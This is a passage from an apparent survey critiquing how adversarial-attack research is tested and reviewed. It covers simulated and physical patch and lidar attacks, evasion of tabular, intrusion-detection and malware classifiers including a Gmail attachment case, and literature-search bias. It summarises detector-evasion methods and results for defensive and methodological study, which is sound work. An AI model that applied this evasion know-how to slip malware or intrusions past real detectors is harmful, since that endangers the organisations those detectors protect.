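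The test also had little chance of showing that the pattern worked. In simulation, the decals had their largest effects on segmentation models, but the segmentation model used in the physical test outlined the clean vehicle well enough in only five of the 24 pairs. The test therefore relied mostly on detection, where the pattern had added at most 2.6 percentage points over the control in simulation. It compared photographs of the vehicle with the decal and without it, so even a few successes would not have shown that the pattern caused them. It is also unclear how the simulated rate of 12.1% arose, since the paper reports rates of no more than 11% for all four detectors at every viewing angle.

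Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies as support, Hartnett and colleagues' desert test and Woo and Lee's comparison of aerial patches. The second is weak support because its figures for physical tests come from an experiment by Du and colleagues, which Shrestha and colleagues cite elsewhere as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that such attacks do transfer.

An attack can also fail because the researchers optimised it badly. Shrestha and colleagues' first patch against the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T had a success rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for the control. The loss had risen during optimisation when it should have fallen, so the low rate did not show that the model was almost immune. After the researchers changed the loss function and how the program chose colours, the rate rose to 5.9%. A failed physical test is therefore more informative if the same patch has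 first worked digitally.

### What simulations control and leave out

Simulation lets researchers test every attack and every control from the same position in the same light, which is almost impossible outdoors. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to compare attacks on object detectors. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes from photographs. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard protocol for testing objects that hide a car from lidar.

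| Work | Held constant | Left out | Comparison with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Scene, weather, sun and camera position for every attack | Printing, real lenses and sensors | Visual test for human readers |
| Yuan and Zhang | The patch and the reconstructed scene as the viewpoint changes | Changing light, weather, motion blur, print defects | Matched photographs of seven scenes |
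| Cheng and colleagues | Sensor layout, position on the roof, starting shape | Reflectivity, and physical trials in the formal protocol | One 3D-printed demonstration |

### PADetBench and its 8,256 evaluations

The benchmark includes 23 attacks and 48 detectors. In the main comparison, Lian and colleagues rendered each attack in 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten weather conditions, eight directions, two vertical angles, five distances and three places. They report 8,256 evaluations, each giving one detector's result on one set of images. Some evaluations cover a single factor, such as weather, so the total is not the number of independent attacks or trials.

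Lian and colleagues calculate an attack's success rate as the share of a detector's average precision on clean vehicles that the attack removes. Comparing the attack with a random texture shows how much of that drop is due to the optimised pattern. With the detector ATSS, average precision was 83.0% for clean vehicles, 47.7% with random noise and 23.1% with a camouflage pattern called ACTIVE. By their formula, the success rate was 72% for ACTIVE, but random noise alone reached 43%. With YOLOv8, the rates were 18% for ACTIVE and 15% for random noise. This control is looser than a size-matched one because some attacks cover the whole car and others only part of it, so one random texture cannot match the area of every attack.

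The attacks also did worse than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because their detectors were newer and their conditions more varied. When they removed bad weather, night scenes and long distances, several attacks on YOLOv7 became notably more effective. An average over the benchmark therefore depends on its mix of conditions. The benchmark includes ten types of weather in equal proportion, which allows a fair comparison between attacks but doesn't represent the weather on any particular road.

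To show how realistic the simulator is, Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick out the simulated images from a set, then reveal that all of them are simulated. This is weak evidence about how attacks perform, because two images can look equally real to a person and still affect a detector differently.

### Reconstructed scenes and matched photographs

Yuan and Zhang start with photographs of a real scene from many positions. They use a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting to turn these into a three-dimensional model made of small, semi-transparent blobs of colour. They then attach a patch to an object in the model and render the scene from new positions to map the distances and angles at which the patch works, which they call its operational envelope.

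To check the method, they printed patches and attached them to seven real objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene and rendered the reconstruction from the same camera positions. They also tried a simpler method, warping a flat patch and pasting it into the image. The table shows how often each version made a classifier output the attacker's chosen label.

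| Distance and viewing angle | Photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Tests with the pasted patch gave badly wrong results at close range and steep angles, where the real patch almost never worked. The reconstruction correctly predicted the real patch's low success rate there, but beyond three metres it predicted success rates about 1.7 times the real ones.

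Yuan and Zhang report a consistency of 99.30%, which is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates. This figure hides the errors at long range because underestimates elsewhere partly cancel them out. It also doesn't show whether the real and rendered patches worked in matching images. If the real patch worked in half the photographs and the rendered patch only in the renders of the other half, the consistency would still be 100%. Comparing the result for each photograph with the result for its matching render would avoid this problem.

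Yuan and Zhang recognise the weakness at long range and base their main conclusions on short and medium distances. They then apply the method to 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, and render 2,457 views of each. The driving results are less certain than the validation suggests, because the matched photographs tested whether a patch made one classifier output a chosen label, while the driving scenes tested whether a patch hid signs from two detectors. The signs were also probably more than three metres from the camera in most views.

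For the hiding attacks, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur without a patch. This removes the detector's ordinary mistakes, but not the effect of covering part of the sign. Their patches cover 20% of the object by default, so a harmless patch of the same size would be a useful control.

### A lidar protocol without road tests

The protocol by Cheng and colleagues is a method for designing an object that makes a lidar detector miss a car when placed on its roof. A program starts with a sphere about the size of a large roof box and moves points on its surface to make the detector perform worse. The program calculates where each laser beam would hit the object and adds those hits to a recorded or simulated scan.

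The table shows the share of each detector's average precision removed by the plain sphere, which serves as a control, and by the better of two optimised shapes. Cheng and colleagues made the shapes using recorded scans and also tested them on simulated scans.

| Detector | Recorded scans, sphere | Recorded scans, optimised | Simulated scans, sphere | Simulated scans, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
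| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

The optimised shape was more effective than the sphere against all four detectors on recorded scans, but on simulated scans it did no better than the sphere against three of them. Success rates were higher in simulation, but any bulky object on the roof would apparently have worked against those three detectors.

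The effect of the sphere also depended on simulated sensor noise. In a scenario where a car cuts in front of the vehicle carrying the lidar, the sphere lowered the average precision of another detector, PointPillars, from 0.61 to 0.58 without noise and from 0.73 to 0.41 with noise. Only measurements with a real sensor can show which simulation is closer to reality.

Cheng and colleagues set reflectivity, the strength of each returning laser pulse, to zero for every point. This isolates the effect of shape and avoids differences between sensors, but it removes information that detectors can use on the road. They left physical trials out of the formal protocol because these are complex, expensive and not standardised. They conclude that simulation can be an effective proxy for physical feasibility. Their one physical demonstration, which used a 3D-printed object on a small car, shows that a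 simulated attack can carry over to a real sensor, but they report no success rate, so it does not show how often this happens.

### How to test a simulator's predictions

Matched photographs, as in Yuan and Zhang's study, are the most direct evidence that a simulator is accurate. They would be more convincing if researchers recorded the simulator's predictions before the physical trial and used scenes, patches and models not used to develop it. Both the simulated and physical tests should include an object without a patch and one with a harmless patch of the same size. Otherwise, a simulator could correctly predict the effect of covering a sign and still be wrong about the effect of the adversarial pattern.

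The comparison should also report each distance, angle and type of light separately, which takes many independent trials. If a patch works in five out of ten physical trials, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%, so the result would be consistent with predictions of both 30% and 70%. With 50 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%. Few groups could run 100 trials for every condition, so it makes sense to concentrate on the conditions that affect the outcome, such as the distances at which a car must begin to brake.

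A less demanding test is whether the simulator ranks attacks correctly. Researchers could print five patches that it predicts will differ widely in strength, then run enough physical trials to rank them. A simulator with no predictive value would get the full order right once in 120 attempts on average. Passing this test would justify using the simulator to choose between patches, even if its predicted success rates were consistently too high.

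## What counts as a real-world test when there is no camera

Cameras and simulators matter only when a model's real input comes from a physical scene. A malware filter takes in files, a network intrusion detector takes in traffic, a credit model takes in form fields, and a language model takes in text, all of which are digital in normal use. A reviewer who sorted studies into digital and physical would label almost all research on these models "digital". A test that sent a working malicious attachment through an email service would be in the same category as one that changed a few numbers in a spreadsheet.

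In fields without cameras, a digital test only changes the numbers a model takes as input, while a real-world test must produce a file, traffic or a record that still works and passes through the whole system.

### Feature space and problem space

Many of these models receive as input only a list of measurements, called features, that software computes from the original object. One such feature is the length of the longest packet in a network connection. In a feature-space attack, the researcher changes those numbers directly, while in a problem-space attack, the researcher changes the file or traffic itself and the software computes new features from the altered version.

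If x is the original object, φ the software that computes its features, f the model and y the correct output, the two attacks look for different things:

Feature space: a change δ such that f(φ(x) + δ) ≠ y

Problem space: a working object x′ such that f(φ(x′)) ≠ y

An attacker who has found a suitable δ still needs an object whose features match it, and such an object may not exist. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe this as a significant barrier. Changing an object to adjust one feature also tends to alter others, which can push the model's output in either direction.

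A loan application shows both problems. Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with a risk score above 3 and, with debts in thousands of euros, calculates the score as follows:

score = 0.5 × total debt − 0.3 × mortgage debt

Mortgage debt lowers the score because, in this invented example, homeowners default less often.

| Version of the application | Mortgage debt | Card debt | Total debt | Score | Decision |
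|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 12 | 3.6 | Rejected |
| Only the total changed | 8 | 4 | 10 | 2.6 | Approved |
| Mortgage debt changed to match | 6 | 4 | 10 | 3.2 | Rejected |
| Card debt changed to match | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.6 | Approved |

The second version is a successful feature-space attack, but a simple check would catch the contradiction between its fields, since 8 and 4 do not add up to 10. Correcting the mortgage field removes the contradiction but also undoes the attack. Correcting the card field works in theory, but a lender may get card balances from a credit agency, where the applicant can't edit them. If the applicant really paid off €2,000, the record would be true and the approval might be correct.

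Researchers disagree about this last case. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) treats keeping the correct answer the same as a practical requirement. It also cites Kireev and colleagues, who argue that the threat is real whenever an attacker reaches the goal with a feasible record, even if the correct answer changes.

### What 53 papers on tabular attacks considered

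Tabular data are records with fixed fields, such as loan applications or summaries of network connections. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers that introduced attacks on models for such data and noted which of eight practical considerations each paper included in its attack or experiments.

| Consideration | Question | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the attack fool the model? | 53 |
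| Feasibility | Does the altered record obey the rules of the data? | 44 |
| Dataset suitability | Do the data fit a realistic attack? | 30 |
| Defence awareness | Does the attack work on a defended model? | 19 |
| Efficiency | How much time or how many queries does it need? | 18 |
| Transferability | Does it work on another model? | 15 |
| Plausibility | Would the record look realistic to an expert? | 11 |
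| Semantic preservation | Is the correct answer still the same? | 6 |

The figure for feasibility is less reassuring than it looks, because a paper could qualify with quite basic checks. In 38 papers, the researchers kept values within valid types and ranges, and in 33 they left alone any fields that an attacker could not change. Only 28 papers dealt with rules between fields, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts, and only 13 covered all three kinds of constraint. The contradictory loan application could therefore have passed the checks in nearly half of the papers.

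Even among the 28 papers, 13 relied at least partly on indirect methods to enforce such rules, mostly generative models that were supposed to learn the relations between fields from examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

The measures of success were also narrow. Most papers reported how often the model was wrong, while one on credit scoring measured how much money the bank would lose. Some researchers used datasets on iris flowers or wine quality, where it is hard to imagine an attacker. The review left out attacks made before feature extraction, so its counts show how carefully researchers imitated real constraints in feature space, but not how often anyone submitted an altered record to a working system.

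### How validity rules change a success rate

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack with and without such rules in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They trained a classifier to recognise network intrusions from four features, including the protocol and the state of the connection, and tried to alter 1,000 records. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed the classifier's output for 81.8% of them. But each category must be marked 1 for present or 0 for absent, and the attack had entered values as high as 247,739. When the researchers changed the altered records back to valid categories after the attack, the rate fell to 42.9%.

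Their software also gives an adjusted rate of 0.12% for the unrestricted attack. It calculates this by multiplying the 81.8% by a weight, here about 0.0014, that shrinks as the altered records move further from the originals. A reviewer could mistake the adjusted rate for the share of records that were both valid and successful.

Altered records can fool a model while remaining valid. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, kept to valid categories and changed the model's output for 89.2% of the records, more than the unrestricted image attack did. On Silva and colleagues' worst-case scale, where 100 is the most robust, the same model scored 73 against the original image attacks and 13 against the methods that kept records valid. Discounting invalid attacks without trying a suitable one would have made a vulnerable model look safe. However, these tests took place only in feature space.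 Nobody produced traffic to match the altered records, so it is unknown whether an intrusion would still work after a change of protocol.

### A malicious attachment sent through Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied the system Gmail uses to check attachments, with permission from the Gmail team. Gmail first looks for signatures of known malware. A file-type classifier called Magika then helps decide which specialised scanner should examine the file. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the file may go to a scanner that was not built to recognise it.

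Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail had the same parameters. This made a white-box attack realistic.

| Test | Files | Restriction | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,130 files of 113 types | None | Magika gives the wrong file type | 90% with 5 bytes changed |
| Classifier alone, working files | Seven common formats | The file must stay valid | Magika gives the wrong file type | 90% with 13 bytes changed |
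| Gmail as a whole | One malicious PDF | The file must stay valid and get past other checks | Gmail delivers the file | Delivered |

The first test is in or very close to feature space, since Magika reads bytes directly. Keeping the files valid raised the number of bytes the attack required from 5 to 13 but did not prevent it. With no limit on bytes, the attack succeeded every time in all seven formats.

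The 90% rate applies only to fooling Magika, although the paper's abstract links it to sending malware over Gmail. The test of Gmail as a whole consisted of one success, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Nasr and colleagues chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and removed its file extension because Gmail also uses extensions to route files. A recipient's computer may fail to open a file without an extension, although this PDF opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They report no result for the same PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unchanged, a control that would have shown how much of the success was due to fooling Magika.

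Google has since deployed a defended version of Magika. Before a file reaches the model, the software scrambles each block of 16 bytes with a secret key, using one round of the encryption method AES. Outsiders can still train their own copies of Magika but cannot reproduce the scrambling without the key. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. These tests again measured only whether Magika misclassified files, so they do not show how much more malware Gmail now stops.

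The number of bytes changed is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. A person may notice a large change to a photograph, but few people inspect the bytes of a PDF. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that an attacker can freely change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes in most common formats.

### The dispute over intrusion detection

Attackers targeting Gmail could download the classifier, and they could send an attachment to their own account to see whether it arrived. They can usually do neither with a network intrusion detection system, which monitors an organisation's traffic for signs of an attack. Its alerts go to the security team, so an outsider does not learn whether a trial attack was detected.

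This is central to elShehaby and Matrawy's argument that such attacks remain impractical. They add that outside attackers seldom know which features a detector uses and can't control all of them. For example, the number of packets the target sends back depends on the target. Other features depend on each other, so an attacker can't freely shorten the gaps between packets while lengthening the whole connection. Changes to the packets may also break the connection or make the attack harmless.

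elShehaby and Matrawy point out that researchers have rarely checked whether altered traffic still does damage. This is a good reason to distrust the published success rates, but an attack that nobody has checked may still work.

They identify three attacks that come close to being practical, and an objection to each:

- Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added random padding to packets, which requires no knowledge of the detector. However, blind changes can also make malicious traffic easier to detect.
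- Ennaji and colleagues (2025) inferred the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor load. These signs also vary for unrelated reasons, and collecting them takes long access to the network.
- Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained substitute detectors, then adjusted the duration, number of packets and amount of data in malicious traffic. They assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

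elShehaby and Matrawy accept that these attacks could still be dangerous, a more cautious position than their title suggests.

Their own experiment tested whether regular retraining protects a detector. They trained three models on a public dataset from 2018, retrained them for each new day of data, and attacked them using gradients from either the current version or a version one or two days old. Current gradients sharply reduced accuracy, but with older gradients it returned to above 90% for all three models.

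This evidence is weaker than it seems. The attacks were white-box and in feature space, like much of the research that elShehaby and Matrawy criticise. They defend this as a test of the strongest attacker against the simplest form of retraining, but their attacker used a single outdated model and did not try to allow for changes. In the Magika experiments, with 10 bytes changed, retraining from a different random start cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 35%, but attackers recovered much of the loss by training several substitute models. The same might work against a detector that changes daily. The intrusion detector's 90% is also an accuracy over the whole test set, in which the researchers had altered harmless records as well, so it does not show what share of the intrusions got through.

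Even researchers who doubt that feature-space attacks are realistic still use them as a standard test. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) used them on about 2,200 model configurations, while stating that they are not particularly practical against intrusion detectors. They reason that a model that resists an attacker with full knowledge will also resist weaker ones. Small networks with about 30 features and the common ReLU activation function did best. But the paper attributes ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, where the attack has trouble obtaining useful gradients. An attacker who does not use gradients would not have that trouble, so the result may not carry over to the simpler attacks that elShehaby and Matrawy consider more realistic.

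The sceptics are right that a high success rate in feature space is weak evidence of an outsider's chances. But to show that those chances are small, someone would have to run complete attacks, with working malicious traffic, against detectors in normal use.

### Language models and the applications around them

People usually use a language model through an application, which may add instructions, filter text or let the model use other software. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 references, separates threats to the model from threats to its surroundings. Of the 52 threats in its tables, 35 target the model itself, nine target the wider system (such as the interface and connected services), five target the infrastructure, and three target the data used to train or specialise the model.

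Moia and colleagues also record which kinds of use each threat affects. In a chatbot, the user controls what the model receives. In an integrated application, other software turns the user's request into a query. An agent can take actions of its own. They also describe deployments by seven design choices, including whether the model has internet access and whether several users share it. A threat's target alone would not separate models from applications, because four of the 35 threats to the model arise only in integrated applications or agents.

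Reviewers cannot use these figures to estimate how much of the research tested finished applications. Moia and colleagues define the target as the element defenders should concentrate on, and their tables do not list how the original researchers tested each threat. An experimenter may have sent text straight to a model or used a complete product with its filters and permissions in place, and only the original papers can show which.

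### Naming the real setting first

Before coding any study, reviewers should write down, for each domain, what access a real attacker would have and what constraints the attack would have to meet. For the domains in this section, a first version could look like this:

| Domain | What an outsider can reach | What must remain true | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware filters | The whole file, and sometimes the filter's verdict | The file opens and still does harm | The product lets the file through |
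| Network intrusion detection | The attacker's own packets, but rarely the alerts | The connection and the attack both work | The running detector raises no alert |
| Tabular records | Only the fields that the person can influence | The fields agree with each other and with outside records | The institution makes the wrong decision |
| Language-model applications | The text and files that the application accepts | The input passes the application's own checks | The application reveals or does something it should not |

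Reviewers can then compare each experiment with the row for its domain. The paper on Gmail would need three entries, because only one of its tests covered the whole product. The access column also needs a date, because white-box access to Gmail's file-type classifier was realistic when Nasr and colleagues attacked it, but not after Google deployed a version with a secret key.

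## How search and selection rules lose physical tests

Reviewers can compare an experiment with the real setting for its domain only if their search finds the experiment and their selection rules keep it. Both steps can lose more physical tests than digital ones. Searches can miss physical tests because researchers describe them in many different words, and selection rules can exclude some because they only check an existing attack, which many reviews do not count as a contribution.

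### How unequal losses add up

Suppose that 20% of the studies on a question include a physical test, and that a search finds 60% of these but 90% of the purely digital studies. Out of 1,000 studies, the search would find 120 physical and 720 digital ones, so the physical share would appear to be 120/840, or about 14%. The search could still seem thorough because it would have found 84% of all the studies.

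Recall is the share of relevant studies that a search finds. If p is the true physical share, and r_p and r_d are the recall for physical and digital studies, then:

observed physical share = p·r_p / (p·r_p + (1 − p)·r_d)

Later selection steps compound these losses. If 120 physical and 720 digital studies remain after the search, and a rule about which journals and conferences to include keeps half of the physical studies but 70% of the digital ones, 60 and 504 are left. The physical share falls from about 14% to under 11%. These percentages are invented because reviewers seldom measure recall separately for the two kinds of study.

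### Search terms

Even a review of physical attacks can use search terms that miss many of them. For a 2025 review of physical attacks on object detectors, researchers combined phrases such as "physical adversarial attack" and "physical adversarial example" with "object detection" or "vehicle detection". They also listed "adversarial patch" and "adversarial camouflage" as synonyms for this kind of attack. The table compares these phrases, allowing for plurals, with the titles of seven studies of detectors or sign recognition.

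| Title | Attack phrase | Target phrase |
|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | Yes | No |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | No | No |
| *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* | No | No |
| *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* | Yes | No |
| *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* | No | No |
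| *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* | Yes | No |
| *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* | Yes | Yes |

Only one title matches both phrases. The actual search would have found more of these papers, because databases usually search abstracts too, and some treat "detector" and "detection" as the same word. But the three papers with neither phrase in their titles include both studies of commercial cars and the best-known negative result on stop signs.

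The review also has a category for attacks that inject signals, such as projected light, lasers aimed at a camera and ultrasound, but none of the search phrases it gives describes them. It presents these phrases as examples, so nobody can repeat the search exactly. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), an extension of PRISMA for literature searches, says reviewers should publish every search string, copied and pasted as they ran it.

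Shapira and colleagues published their search terms for the FRAME dataset. They ran more than 250 queries in Google Scholar, most of which pair a type of attack with one of seven fields, as in "White-Box Evasion attack Computer Vision". None contains "physical", "patch", "camouflage", "spoofing" or "sensor". Such a query can still return a paper on printed patches, but the many papers on digital attacks on computer vision may rank above it. The speech queries also lack "over the air", a common term for attacks played through a loudspeaker. The low shares of physical tests in FRAME could therefore be partly due to its search terms.

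*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* searched for papers that contained "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", plus a general term such as "deep learning" or "image classification". It reports that the general terms helped filter out irrelevant fields, including robotics. A researcher who imitated a one-pixel change with a small sticker or a laser dot would probably describe the sticker or the laser without using either phrase, so the search would miss the paper.

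*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple) opens with the example of stickers on a stop sign that mislead an autonomous vehicle. But its search required a phrase such as "agentic AI", "autonomous agent" or "decision-making loop", and the search terms included neither "vehicle" nor "robot". The search would therefore probably have missed most papers on that example.

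### A search string in blocks

Kitchenham (2007), in *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*, recommends splitting the review question into parts, listing synonyms for each part, and joining synonyms with OR and parts with AND. For the question "How often do physical attacks make camera or lidar systems fail?", a first version could look like this:

| Block | Terms |
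|---|---|
| Attack | `adversarial NEAR/3 (attack* OR example* OR patch* OR sticker* OR camouflage OR object* OR sign*)` OR `spoof*` OR `"sensor attack*"` OR `"signal injection"` OR `"laser attack*"` |
| Target | `"object detect*"` OR `"traffic sign*"` OR `"stop sign*"` OR `"face recognition"` OR `"autonomous driving"` OR `vehicle*` OR `car` OR `lidar` OR `drone*` OR `robot*` |
| Test | `physical*` OR `"real world"` OR `print*` OR `outdoor*` OR `"test track"` OR `"closed loop"` OR `commercial` |

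The asterisk stands for any ending, and NEAR/3 finds words within three words of each other. The syntax for these commands varies between databases, and some databases have no equivalent.

Reviewers should run "Attack AND Target" on titles, abstracts and keywords. They should add the test block only where a database searches full texts, because the abstract of a mostly digital paper may not mention a small camera trial. The word "spoof" will bring in many papers about people holding up photographs to fool face recognition, which reviewers must discard by hand. Excluding "generative adversarial network" would save time, but it would also remove papers on attacks that use such networks to design patches.

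### Measuring recall with known studies

"Attack AND Target" matches all seven titles in the earlier table, but this is weak evidence of good recall because anyone can write a string to fit seven known titles. Kitchenham advises testing trial strings against studies reviewers already know are relevant, often called a seed set.

To test the new search string fairly, reviewers could collect 40 physical studies without using it, by asking experts and checking the reference lists of earlier reviews. They would use 20 to improve the string and keep the other 20 for a single test at the end. A similar set of digital studies would show whether recall differs between physical and digital studies.

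If the string finds 12 of the 20 test studies, its estimated recall for physical tests is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. In the example at the start of this section, where the observed share was 14%, the true share could then be anywhere from about 16% to 29%, even if the reviewers knew the recall for digital studies exactly. A seed set of this size is therefore enough to detect a poor search but too small to correct the observed share precisely. Even if the string finds all 20, the one-sided lower bound on its recall is 86%.

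The recall estimate also depends on which studies are in the set. Famous papers are easy to find, so a set of only those would overstate recall. A useful set would include studies of patches, projected light and false lidar signals, from several research communities and years. It should also include failures, such as Hartnett and colleagues' desert test.

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues of attacks on tabular data shows how low the recall of a database search can be. They searched four databases for papers that contained "tabular data" and either "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example". After removing duplicates, they had 853 papers, of which 22 met their criteria. Other methods found 31 more. The database search therefore found only 42% of the 53 papers in the final review, and its true recall may be lower, since all the methods may have missed some papers.

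The search wording is the most likely explanation. Of the 53 papers, 19 concern cybersecurity, where researchers may write about network traffic or phishing without calling their data "tabular". Research on physical attacks has the same problem, because a paper on lidar spoofing may not use the term "adversarial example".

### Following citations

Citation chasing, also called snowballing, can find papers that use unexpected words. In the procedure from Wohlin's *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*, reviewers start with a set of papers that meet their criteria, then check the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. They repeat this with every newly included paper until a round finds nothing new, then ask the most active authors whether anything is missing.

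Wohlin gives an example from research on software teams in different countries. A database search missed a relevant paper because the paper used the term "cross-continent" development, but following citations led to it.

Citation chasing can fail when two communities do not cite each other, so Wohlin recommends choosing starting papers from each. For physical attacks, that means starting with at least one paper each from security, computer vision, robotics and sensor engineering. If all the starting papers concern printed patches, the reviewers may never find research on radar attacks.

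Felizardo, Souza and colleagues, in *Assessing diversity in creating seed set for snowballing search*, tested whether varied starting papers help. They repeated two software engineering reviews, choosing starting papers with different authors, years and places of publication. They compared the searches using relative recall:

relative recall = studies found by the new search / all studies found by either search

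Relative recall was 0.97 with the varied papers, compared with 0.921 for the original method. Precision, the share of examined papers that were relevant, rose from 0.006 to 0.019, so reviewers would examine about 53 papers for each relevant one instead of 167. These results are encouraging but limited, because they come from two reviews in another field and relative recall leaves out any study that both searches missed.

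The tabular review also suggests that searching beyond databases is worth the extra work. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 65 candidates through citations and 37 more among the top 100 results in Google Scholar. Of these 102 papers, 31 (30%) met the criteria, compared with 2.6% of the papers from the databases.

### Databases, venues and ranked lists

Even a good search string misses papers in venues that the reviewers do not search. Shapira and colleagues used a list of high-impact journals and conferences for FRAME that covers machine learning, security and computer vision well, but includes no robotics conference, no optics journal and only one transport journal. Research on patches that disrupt robot arms, or on lasers that blind cameras, might well appear in the robotics, optics and transport venues that the list omits.

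The 53 papers in the tabular review came from 46 venues, counting preprints as one venue, and only 16 of these venues are on FRAME's list. The list would have kept between 16 and 19 of the papers, or about a third, depending on how many each venue contributed. A list of prestigious venues can therefore leave out most of the research on a question, although this comparison does not show whether such a list removes more physical tests than digital ones.

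Limiting a review to a list of prestigious venues also excludes preprints. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that some of the most cited papers on tabular attacks were still available only as preprints. Lu and colleagues' reply in the 2017 stop-sign dispute also seems to exist only as a preprint, so such a review would omit it but include the paper on stickers that fooled classifiers.

Several of these reviews restricted their sources in similar ways. The 2025 object-detection review drew mainly on 17 named journals and conferences, none of them in robotics or transport. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* required papers to come from a "reputable" journal or conference but did not define the word. That review, the tabular review and the review by Radanliev and colleagues accepted only papers in English. It is unknown how many physical tests these rules excluded.

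A single large database can also miss relevant papers. In one of the reviews that Felizardo and colleagues repeated, five of the 13 original starting papers were not in Scopus, one of the largest databases of research papers. Reviewers of physical attacks should therefore combine a broad database with one that covers engineering conferences, and search preprints separately. Instead of filtering by venue, they can record where each study appeared and check whether the conclusion changes when they leave out the less prestigious venues. Kitchenham accepts restrictions to particular journals or conferences if reviewers justify them.

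Cut-offs by rank raise a similar problem. The 2025 object-detection review examines the "top 200 articles" but does not explain how they were ranked or how many others the search found. A ranking that favours frequently cited papers is likely to put recent studies and failed replications near the bottom. Rethlefsen and colleagues accept that teams sometimes have to stop early, because a search engine can return more results than anyone can read, but they ask teams to report the limit and the reason for it.

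Reviewers can test a cut-off by reading a random sample of the records below it. Suppose 2,000 records remain unread and a random sample of 100 contains no relevant study. At 95% confidence, nearly 60 relevant studies could still be among the 2,000. That could be more than the review has already included, so finding none in a sample of this size would not justify stopping.

### Rules that exclude replications and failures

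Selection rules that suit one review question can exclude relevant papers from a review of another. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded papers that only applied established attacks, because they wanted to know how researchers design attacks on tabular data. In a review of how dangerous physical attacks are, the same rule would exclude Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests on commercial cars, which used three existing attacks, and Lu and colleagues' test of another group's stop sign.

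Both reported much less success than the original papers. A rule that admits only new attacks leaves out such results, which tends to raise the average success rate.

A requirement that attacks be deployable can have a similar effect. The 2025 object-detection review included only attacks that were "implementable in a physical environment". Reviewers could take a failed outdoor test as proof that an attack isn't implementable and exclude the study. Suppose 30 attacks worked in front of a camera and ten did not. If the reviewers kept all 30 successes but only two of the failures, the apparent success rate would rise from 75% to 94%.

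The same wording can also admit studies with no physical test, because a patch can be printable even if its designers tried it only on image files. The rule should therefore be based on what the researchers tested, whether or not the attack worked.

Reviews that require complete documentation can exclude tests of commercial products. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* excluded papers that did not provide dataset names, model configurations or experimental results. This rule is reasonable for attacks on image files, but someone who tests a commercial car by driving it past an altered sign may not use a dataset and usually cannot know the configuration of the manufacturer's model.

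| Common rule | What it can remove | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| The study introduces a new attack | Replications and tests of known attacks on products | The study reports an original test, whoever designed the attack |
| The attack is deployable in the physical world | Attacks that failed in front of a camera | The researchers exposed a real sensor to the attack, whatever the result |
| The paper gives the dataset and model configuration | Tests on commercial products | The paper identifies the dataset and model, or the product and its version |
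| The abstract mentions a physical test | Small camera trials in mostly digital papers | If the abstract is unclear, two reviewers check the full text |
| The paper appeared in a reputable venue | Preprints, theses and technical reports | The report describes the target, the trials and the definition of success |

These rules also let in weaker studies, so reviewers still have to appraise each one. A badly run replication deserves little weight, but readers can judge that only if the review includes it and explains the problem.

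### Papers that disappear along the way

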